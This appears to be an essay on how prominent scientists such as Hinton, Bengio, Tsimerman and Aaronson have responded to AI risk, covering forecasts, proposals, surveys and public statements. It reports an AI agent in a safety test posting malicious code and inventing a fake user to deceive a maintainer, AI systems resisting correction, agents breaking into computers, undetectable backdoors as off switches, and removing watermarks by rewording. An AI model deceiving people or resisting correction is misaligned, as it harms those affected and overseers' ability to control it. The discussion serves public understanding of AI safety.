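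Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Christiano's evidence included a British safety test from earlier in the year. In the test, an AI agent posted malicious code to a public software project, then invented a second user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. Hinton asked how people could supervise a system much more intelligent than they are, and compared this to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

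### How likely he thinks a catastrophe is

The coin flip was Christiano's estimate. Hinton's own statements have been lower or vaguer:

| Date | How soon machines might match or overtake people | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A takeover is "a very long way off" | No figure |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less | No figure |
| June 2025 | No new estimate | 10–20% that AI wipes out humanity |
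| August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | No new figure |
| February 2026 | Within 20 years, citing most experts | "Toast" if nobody finds a solution first |
| November 2026 | Sooner than he ever believed | "A significant chance" |

News reports usually give Hinton's 10–20% figure without a deadline, which prevents a proper comparison with Christiano's forecast. Hinton also did not calculate it. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that people don't know how to estimate such probabilities because they have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves. He said that some people put the risk below 1%, and that his friend Yann LeCun expected people always to stay in control. The figure is best read as Hinton's judgement that the danger is serious but catastrophe is not the most likely outcome.

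Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. He told the Canadian senators that his 2016 prediction of unemployment among radiologists had not come true. Hospitals did start using AI to read scans, but they also ordered far more scans, so radiologists kept their jobs. He was roughly right about the technology but wrong about how people would respond to it. A forecast of an AI takeover depends on both, since governments and companies may act on the warning signs. At the same hearing, he compared predicting AI to seeing in fog, where the view is clear for a short distance and then disappears. He said that ten years earlier, even enthusiasts like him would not have predicted today's language models.

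### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when they could no longer control it. He argued that keeping AI systems submissive would fail because they would be clever enough to get round any restriction, as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

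Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quoted Hinton as saying that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct to care, because they wouldn't want people to die. His argument relies on a tendency that is usually a worry, since a caring machine would resist losing its care just as Bostrom's paperclip machine would resist being switched off. But such a machine would also protect any mistakes in its values, so if it had a slightly wrong idea of what was good for people, they might be unable to correct it. This is why Russell wanted machines to remain uncertain about what people want. Hinton's claim also covers only most of the AI mothers, and one exception might be enough to cause disaster.

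The comparison exaggerates how much control a baby has, since a baby can get its mother out of bed at night but doesn't decide where the family lives. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN at the same conference that he had framed the problem wrongly. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton might have preferred that too, but he was assuming that machines would become much more intelligent than people, and Li didn't say how people would keep their agency if that happened.

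Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment start-up Softmax, also preferred a different relationship, and thought developers should build cooperation between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values in AI. LeCun was more welcoming. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he called the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which engineers build in goals and guardrails that the system can't override. His guardrails included empathy, obedience to people and many simple rules, such as a robot not swinging its arm near people while it holds a kitchen knife. This is more concrete than Hinton's version. But any list of rules will leave things out, as Russell had warned, and Hinton expects a superintelligent machine to stop obeying people.

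TechCentral.ie cited the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that a mother's care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring and might stop when its incentives changed. People would be safe with a machine that always behaved as if it cared, so the missing biology matters less than it seems to. The difficulty is making the behaviour last, and Hinton has no method for that. At Ai4 he said it wasn't clear to him how to do it technically, and six months later he told the Canadian senators that nobody knew whether it was possible.

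When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". Balogh (2026) quoted that answer in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and tried to begin the work. Balogh argued that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so in his experiments one network teaches another to care and is then removed.

The second network, the child, acts in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water, which may be poisoned. The child has two steps in which to respond, and it can also earn a reward from a task of its own. It learns to score every possible action between 0 and 1 for how acceptable the consequences would be for the other person, taking into account what the child could still do afterwards. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Handing it over scores 0. Carrying on with the task scores 0.2, because too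 little time would be left to help safely. Replacing the water scores 1. If any action scores at least 0.5, a veto blocks all actions that score less, so the child replaces the water however large the reward for its own task.

Balogh proved that a gentler design, in which the program multiplies each action's reward by its score, fails. If helping had a reward of 3 and a score of 1, it would be worth 3, and ignoring the person at a score of 0.2 would win as soon as the task paid more than 15. With the veto, no reward would be large enough to make ignoring the person win.

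The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but Balogh wrote the definition of harm himself. A protected rule enforced the veto, so in practice it is closer to Bengio's guardrail than to an instinct. Balogh had no general result on whether the child would keep its care if it could remove it, and Hinton's hopes depend on it doing so.

### Why Hinton warns and Bengio builds

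When Hinton resigned, he told MIT Technology Review that he was "too old to do technical work", and *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reported that he would turn to philosophical matters. Bengio was 59 that spring and already had a new training method he could redirect towards safety. Age explains part of the difference, but Hinton also had no technical idea he believed in. In the New Yorker interview he said, "I have no advice", and hoped that clever young people would work on the problem.

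Warning the public was probably the best use of Hinton's time. He told Canadian senators that perhaps 1% of AI researchers were working on the existential threat. One more researcher, in his late seventies, would have made little difference. Hardly anyone else could tell a room of politicians that he had helped to invent the technology and was now afraid of it. He could also start at once, whereas Bengio needed about two years to move from new research questions to a working institute.

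Warning the public also leaves Hinton more independent than running a research programme would. He has no laboratory to pay for, while Bengio has to raise money for Scientist AI. AI research needs computing power that universities can't afford. Hinton told the senators about a student who could have had 100 specialised chips to himself at the Vector Institute in Toronto, but left to work for Elon Musk, who had 100,000. Professors increasingly take a second job with a company to get such resources, which makes it awkward to criticise that company. Hinton can criticise anyone, and former students who work in the labs still tell him what is happening there.

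The weakness of Hinton's role is that people he alarms will ask what to do, though he has more of an answer now than he had in 2023. He wants companies to test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results, and he wants independent evaluators to test them too. This would reduce harms such as chatbots encouraging suicide, which he thinks should be a crime when the company hasn't tested for it. But it wouldn't show anyone how to control a superintelligent machine. Bengio has a design and a theorem that other researchers can criticise and perhaps improve. If Hinton persuades governments to pay for more safety research, they will need ideas like Bengio's to spend the money on.

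At the Ai4 conference in August 2026, Hinton shared the stage with Li and Andrew Ng, who both criticised alarming talk about AI. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports Li's view that fear doesn't help people learn or policymakers make rational policy. Ng, who once led Google's AI research group Google Brain, accused the leading labs of spreading fear to get laws against models that anyone can download. He described a high-school student who had become depressed because she saw no point in learning to write when ChatGPT did it so well. Ng's point about motives doesn't apply to Hinton, who has left the industry and said at the same event that people like Musk and Mark Zuckerberg shouldn't decide how governments regulate it. Li's point is harder to answer as long as the worst danger has no known remedy. Hinton replied that there would be problems unless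 people worried now.

He has also been unclear on the policy question that divides people most, whether to slow AI down, and a politician could find support for either side in his interviews. In February 2026 he told the Canadian senators that he didn't believe in slowing AI down, because it was too useful for anyone to stop. In September he said that the labs' calls for a slowdown were better than nothing but not enough. He likes to compare regulation to a steering wheel instead of a brake. In November, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow it down. But in the words she quoted, he only asked whether it is better to join a company that worries about safety or to try to slow everything down.

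Another danger is that listeners trust a famous scientist on subjects he knows little about. The Canadian senators asked Hinton about digital borders, data stored by American companies and a guaranteed basic income. He said several times that he was no expert, called himself "a complete amateur at policy" and referred a question about international organisations to Bengio. Senator Flordeliz Osler answered that nobody at the table would call him an amateur at anything. But Hinton also speculated that the real purpose of the US Department of Government Efficiency had been to collect data for corrupting elections, a subject on which a Nobel Prize for neural networks gives him no special authority.

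A famous scientist can do more lasting damage by backing a research programme than by making a public proposal, because money and young researchers may follow the name instead of the idea. If Bengio's Scientist AI fails, the people who joined the project will have lost years. Hinton's maternal-instinct proposal was much less developed, and it still made international news within days. But he didn't raise money for it or hire anyone to pursue it, so very little would be lost if it turned out to be worthless.

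Bengio shows that one person can both warn the public and run a research programme, at least with a large staff. LawZero's researchers develop Scientist AI, and a separate team writes the international report that he chairs, which leaves him time to testify and give interviews. A scientist who warns of a danger while raising money for his own solution gives sceptics a reason to doubt the warning, but he can also answer people who ask what to do about the danger.

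Hinton also connects his public warnings to safety research by referring his audience to specialists, which takes less work than inventing a research agenda. He recommended Grosse and another Toronto safety researcher, David Duvenaud, to the Canadian senators, and Duvenaud testified later the same morning. At the Toronto lecture series named after Hinton, Christiano presented the technical argument to an audience drawn by Hinton's name. This approach requires Hinton to judge whose work deserves attention and his listeners to trust that judgement. Hinton had left a company so that he could speak freely, but Christiano had ties to one, having just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

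## Jacob Tsimerman and others from mathematics and theoretical computer science

Jacob Tsimerman was one of four mathematicians who received the Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 23 July 2026. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, quoted what he said afterwards about his plans: "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI." He was going there to work on safety.

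Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto instead of resigning, and the podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the ceremony, described his departure from academia as temporary. On 8 September Hemmadi reported that he had taken the leave to work at OpenAI. By then Tsimerman was also launching the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) as its scientific director. Be Giant covered the launch two days later and called him a Toronto professor, but did not discuss the OpenAI job. Neither report gives a starting date or describes his work at the company. He probably did take up the post, but it is unclear how much time he gives it while also directing MAISI.

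### Why he moved

Tsimerman had been worrying about AI for about a decade. In 2025 he wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* with Andrew Critch, who had been the first research scientist at Russell's centre in Berkeley. The paper (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) responds to people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask how. It defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans and sorts scenarios into five categories. These are unintentional omnicide and intentional omnicide by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first it fits, so every possible case has exactly one place.

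In the unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights and then most of the world's jobs, spending power and votes. Solar panels earn more on farmland than crops do, and most people starve. In the scenario about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses another line, until the fighting kills almost everyone.

The classification is complete because of how Critch and Tsimerman defined the categories, and it doesn't indicate how likely any of them is. It does show that alignment covers only part of the danger, since only one of the five categories requires an AI system to want people dead. They proposed no remedies because any remedy gives somebody the power to enforce it, and they considered who should have that power a political question outside the paper's scope.

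His other reason was the effect he expected AI to have on mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published on the day of the award, he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared he would be preparing them for careers that might not exist. He also said that what he loves about mathematics is solving hard problems, preferably first. A machine that always solved them first would take away much of his reason for doing mathematics.

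So he had less to lose by leaving than a mathematician who mainly enjoys understanding old theories. According to Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI With Me*, a newsletter by a New Scientist reporter who interviewed him, he had not yet found the same joy in AI research but felt compelled by the size of the risks.

His forecast has held up well so far. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on well-known open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* reported. Terence Tao argued in a lecture at the Philadelphia congress that computers will take over problem-solving, but people will still have to understand the proofs and explain them to one another.

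### What mathematicians could add

Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could study how systems of many AI agents behave and prove that these systems won't act in unintended ways. Such proofs might matter in cases like the drone scenario, where every drone follows its instructions and the disaster comes from how the instructions interact. Testing one drone at a time would not reveal the problem. He also wants to know how to extract what a neural network has learned from the "pile of numbers" inside it, which is the aim of interpretability.

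Tsimerman made his name partly by moving tools between subjects. With Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe, he took methods from his work on the André–Oort conjecture into Hodge theory, another part of geometry, and in 2018 they used them to prove a conjecture from the 1970s. That conjecture was already precise when they started, whereas nobody has yet stated precisely what there is to prove in AI safety. Tsimerman told Be Giant that mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" working where they don't know the answers. They are less used to having to work out what the question is, although some of the best mathematics has begun that way.

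Theoretical computer scientists may have more practice at this. Cryptographers once had only a vague idea of what made a code secure. In the 1980s they settled on a definition: roughly, an eavesdropper who knows that a message is one of two candidates can't identify it noticeably better than by guessing. They could then prove codes secure under stated assumptions. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields who hope to do the same for AI safety. They want to define safety properties in advance, design systems that provably have them, and find out which guarantees are impossible. They also plan to study whether guarantees survive when people combine several systems, which is close to Tsimerman's question about agents.

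RESI's founders correctly point out that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. But their model is cryptography, where security is easier to define than safety is for AI. A secure code can be defined in terms of only messages and an eavesdropper with limited computing power, while a definition of safe behaviour has to cover what happens to people. Critics of Tegmark's proposals thought this was where the difficulty lay.

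Tsimerman's forecast also raises a problem for his plan. If AI overtakes mathematicians by the summer of 2028, it will presumably overtake them at the mathematics of safety too. Human mathematicians would then have about 18 months from the institute's first semester to prove anything a machine could not soon prove better. They might be useful for longer in choosing definitions and checking that a theorem means what people think it means, because people shouldn't leave that work entirely to the AI systems the theorem is about. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), published in Time in November, Tsimerman called mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundations of AI, a role that doesn't depend on people proving theorems faster than machines.

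### The institute's first semester

MAISI will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area, near the big AI companies and many safety organisations, and its first full research semester begins in January 2027. With an initial grant from Coefficient Giving, it will bring in up to 30 mathematics professors for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. It will run much like a mathematics department, with learning and research seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman wants people to learn the existing theory quickly instead of reinventing it.

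The institute will skip peer review when that would slow it down, and publish results as lecture notes or blog posts. Although Tsimerman likes being first, he told Be Giant that MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped" if somebody else solved the problem before it opened. Fast publication is normal in AI research, and false theorems are usually easy to expose. It is harder to notice when a true theorem is about the wrong model of an AI system, and newcomers are more likely to make that mistake, so the institute will need experienced safety researchers to read its work whether or not it is peer reviewed.

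The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute had already announced a similar but shorter programme, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, for November and December 2025, organised by Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. A semester is long enough for professors to learn the basics and start a project, but few will finish one. The semester's effect will depend largely on whether they keep working on safety after they go home.

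### What other mathematicians said

Spektrum, a German science magazine, reported that the move brought him harsh criticism. One mathematics professor, speaking anonymously to Coda Story, called it "a dick move". *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) quoted a different complaint from Luca Ambrogioni, a machine-learning professor: "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager." The comparison implies that the work is beneath Tsimerman. But if AI is about to surpass mathematicians, as Tsimerman expects, his mathematical talent will lose much of its value wherever he uses it.

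The complaint about OpenAI is more serious. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that AI companies present mathematics as the hardest thing people do, so a model that has "solved math" seems able to solve everything. Hiring a Fields medallist on the day of the award fits that pitch very well, even if he spends his time looking for dangers. Many mathematicians were angry with the industry for other reasons, including its use of their work without credit and the prospect that a few companies will decide who gets the best tools. Max Weinreich, of the City University of New York, urged colleagues to use their intellectual authority to oppose AI's development. By October the anger had become a problem for OpenAI, which pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math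 foundation* (2026).

Tsimerman did not respond to Coda Story's request for comment, but he answered some of these points elsewhere. When the New Scientist reporter objected to "doomy" language, he asked whether she would say the same to somebody warning about nuclear weapons. This is a good reply to a complaint about tone but a poor defence of his choice of employer, because a physicist who warned about nuclear weapons while working in a bomb factory would still have to explain why he worked there. Tsimerman explained his own choice to the Toronto Star, saying that no question today matters more than AI safety and that he can work on it best inside a machine-learning lab.

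### Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson is a complexity theorist who studies how much computing a problem requires, and he is best known for his work on quantum computers. In June 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, for one year and then a second.

His best-known result there was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would identify text written by a language model. Such a model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which can be parts of words.) Aaronson replaced the random pick with one that only looks random. A secret key, combined with the last few words, produces a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The program then picks the word with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's probability.

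Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.8 and "large" 0.2. If the key produces 0.5 for "big" and 0.9 for "large", the program compares 0.5^1.25 (about 0.42) with 0.9^5 (about 0.59) and writes "large", which has the higher value. If the key had produced 0.8 for "large", its value would have been about 0.33 and the program would have written "big". Over many such choices, each word appears as often as its probability requires, so the quality of the writing doesn't suffer.

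Anyone with the key can recompute *r* for each word of a text, and it tends to be high for words a watermarked model chose. The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)), which averages 1 per word in ordinary text. In watermarked text, the average would be 1.5 if each word had been a choice between two equally likely options. After 400 words, the total would be about 600 for watermarked text and 400 for ordinary text, which would almost never exceed 500 by chance. There is no signal where only one next word is likely, as in a famous quotation, and a user can remove the watermark by having another program reword the text.

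OpenAI built a working prototype of a text watermark in 2022 but didn't release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI also objected that translation would defeat the watermark, and that watermarking might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language. Those concerns are reasonable, but Google DeepMind still put its own text watermark into Gemini and published the method in *Nature* that October.

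Aaronson returned to Texas in 2024 and started an alignment group there, alongside his work on quantum computing. At OpenAI, he had been interested in an idea from cryptography. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. Aaronson suggested that developers might use such a backdoor as an off switch that the AI system couldn't locate. This wouldn't be enough alone, because a clever system might still build a successor without the switch. A university group can study the question without help from an AI lab.

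### Inside or outside

Bengio's October letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, advised safety-minded researchers to do the opposite of what Tsimerman had done three months earlier. Aaronson's experience supports both men. Only someone who controls how ChatGPT picks its words can watermark its text, and at OpenAI he had engineers who could build the watermark. But the company decided whether to use it, and the risk of losing customers counted against it. The stakes were fairly low, since a watermark mostly catches cheating and propaganda. A safety measure that threatened a whole product would presumably meet more resistance.

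The people around Aaronson also left. Jan Leike, who had recruited him, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought people were giving up one by one. This supports Bengio's pessimism about what safety staff can achieve from inside a company, but it is also evidence against his remedy, because OpenAI went on building more capable models after about half the group left.

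Critch and Tsimerman's paper contains another argument against leaving, though they didn't intend it as one. In their scenario about institutions, employees of robotics companies who still trust their governments resign as tension grows. Those who remain are increasingly hostile to outside control, and one company eventually releases a biological weapon. AI labs may likewise become less cautious if their most cautious people leave. Bengio's advice would work better if enough people left together to slow a company down, or if those who left explained why publicly.

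As a senior entrant, Tsimerman has more power to object than the junior staff who make up most of a safety team. He has a professorship to go back to, and if he resigned in protest, it would be news around the world. His fame also makes his presence a more valuable endorsement for OpenAI, so if he stays and keeps quiet, he does more harm than a junior researcher would.

There are some signs that he won't. In late July he welcomed an open letter from employees of frontier labs calling on the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. He also told New Scientist that every new model should face stringent tests, under international arrangements like the nuclear treaties. But he took both positions around the time he announced the move, before he could have felt any pressure from the job.

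MAISI gives Tsimerman a place to work outside OpenAI's control, though its independence would look doubtful if its scientific director were still on OpenAI's payroll when it had awkward findings to publish about OpenAI's models. MAISI also weakens his case for working inside a lab at all. Aaronson needed OpenAI to build his watermark, but a general theory of how groups of agents behave requires much less from a company, at least until somebody wants to test it on the most capable models. For now, OpenAI can mostly offer Tsimerman an education in how those models work, and a year or two there might be enough.

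## Whether famous names made AI risk more credible

One reason to want senior scientists in AI safety was that other people would believe them. There is some evidence about how AI researchers, the general public and governments each responded to their warnings.

### What AI researchers thought

The best evidence about researchers comes from surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, in which AI Impacts asked them to judge an argument by Russell. The question named him and quoted his 2014 reply to Lanier, including the point that a system will often set variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Respondents then answered "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" by choosing one of five options, from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field".

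*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered the same two conferences, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) added three more conferences and a journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the three surveys.

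| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Russell's problem is very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| It is among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Society should give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |

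Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so some of these figures come from far fewer people. Only 167 answered the 2016 question about priorities.

The share of researchers who thought Russell's problem at least very important rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then slipped to 54% in 2023. The whole rise came before the second survey closed on 3 August 2022, when Hinton was still at Google, ChatGPT didn't exist and Bengio had not yet changed his mind. The third survey took place in autumn 2023, after both men had spoken out and thousands of people had signed public letters about AI. Its results give little sign that the two Turing Award winners had quickly won over their profession. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On a separate question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the average answer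 barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Russell is a better candidate. Between 2016 and 2022 he founded his centre, published *Human Compatible* and revised the textbook. Over the same period, the share of researchers who thought his problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI rose from 8% to 27%. But language models also began to produce fluent text in those years, and the field of AI safety grew. Each survey also reached different people, so some of the rise may come from new researchers entering the profession rather than existing ones changing their minds. And because every version of the question named Russell, nobody can tell how much his name helped. AI Impacts could have tested this by leaving his name out of the question for half the respondents.

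Critics have objected to the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, and said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions were asked from an existential-risk perspective. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of very intelligent machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, which is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey.

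The 5% estimate from AI Impacts' 2023 survey is not a reliable forecast. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, but three years later OpenAI released hundreds of results on open questions. The trend across surveys is more reliable than the 5% estimate itself, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same.

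Researchers seem much less concerned about existential risk when asked to name the one thing that worries them most about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put that question to researchers in mid-2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, while malicious use came top with 11%. The team analysed 4,260 responses, more than AI Impacts had. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses it analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

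O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to a debate dominated by a few powerful voices. It is fair evidence that most of Hinton and Bengio's colleagues don't share their view of what matters most. But the two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could still name fraud or unemployment, which are far more likely.

Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. The questions were different, so the size of the change is uncertain. Any real change followed a summer in which AI agents broke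 into other organisations' computers, which would worry researchers regardless of who was warning them.

### What the public thought

Many Americans were worried about AI before the best-known scientists spoke out. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults polled by YouGov said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The questions were worded differently, but the two results don't suggest a large rise in concern after Hinton and Bengio began their campaigns.

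The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that by September 2026 about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from that year, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most people wanted to slow development, not stop it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also notes that most people worry more about concrete problems, such as losing their jobs, than about extinction.

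Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher unknown to the public, set off the September alarm when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that one of his posts had 24.1 million views within two days. Coxon had no prize, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and was giving up his job. Better-known researchers then supported him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Senior scientists may matter most when people have just heard a frightening claim from a stranger and want to know whether it is respectable.

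To measure what a famous name adds, researchers would have to show the same warning to randomly chosen groups and attribute it to a different person in each. None of these polls did that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes a little closer, because it compares the audience's opinions before and after they heard a case for concern at a Harvard book talk that March. But everyone attended the same event, so any change could be due to the speaker, the argument or the discussion. People who go to such a talk are also not typical.

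Eminent scientists do not always persuade an audience. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. LeCun and Bengio had the same Turing Award, so it was unlikely to give either side an advantage.

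### The joint statements and what governments did

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the first of the big statements on 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Elon Musk signed the statement, and more than 30,000 others eventually did too. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. None of the leading labs paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

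The letter did reach politicians. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter but shared its central concern, and they called for a world summit on AI.

The second statement, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, asked for much less and gained broader support. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Russell and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives would have been unlikely to sign a demand that they stop work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as evidence of a broad consensus among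 researchers. This is weak evidence, because only people who agree with a statement sign it. The surveys, which also reached people who disagreed, show that researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously but disagree about how likely it is.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023 and attributed it to leading developers, academics and experts. Russell and Bengio had testified to the US Senate in July. In November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged in a declaration signed at Bletchley Park that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to support the scientific report that Bengio went on to chair.

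This is the best evidence that the scientists' names mattered, but company leaders had influence too. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the same three AI companies six days before the statement came out. A minister could ignore a few worried professors or a few executives with products to sell more easily than both groups in agreement, and nobody can say which group mattered more.

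Support from eminent scientists was not enough to carry a proposal that would have burdened AI companies. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and Russell backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and could have made them liable for failing to. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did much of the industry, so Governor Gavin Newsom had expert advice to follow whichever way he decided. He vetoed the bill that September and asked a group including Li to advise him on a replacement. A year later he signed a less demanding law, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

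The third statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, appeared in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao signed, but the organisers no longer relied mainly on scientists. They also recruited Prince Harry, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The chief executives who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one.

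In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The 1,171 employees who signed it include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

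The Trump administration was not persuaded. That September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported its answer that "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. Hendrix quoted the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". This objection concerns rivalry between countries, and a government can hold it while accepting everything the scientists say about the danger. Evidence that China would also slow down might answer it, but adding another Nobel laureate to the list would not.

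### Eminent scientists who were not persuaded

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the best-known dissenter. When his name appeared falsely among the signatories of the pause letter, he wrote that he disagreed with its premise. He has argued that worrying about controlling a superintelligence is premature because language models lack abilities that even a house cat has, such as understanding the physical world, remembering and planning. He also thinks that wanting to dominate is a trait of social animals like people, not a result of intelligence. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

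LeCun's argument about cats now looks weakest, because a machine can break into computers or solve research problems in mathematics without understanding physical objects such as furniture. His argument about dominance doesn't answer Russell's, which doesn't depend on a machine wanting to rule. His comparison with jet engines is the most serious of the three. Engineers learned from test engines that failed, and in 2026 AI companies were likewise learning from agents that misbehaved without causing a catastrophe. The comparison fails only if some system becomes able to prevent its own correction before people have learned enough. LeCun and Hinton mainly disagree about whether that will happen.

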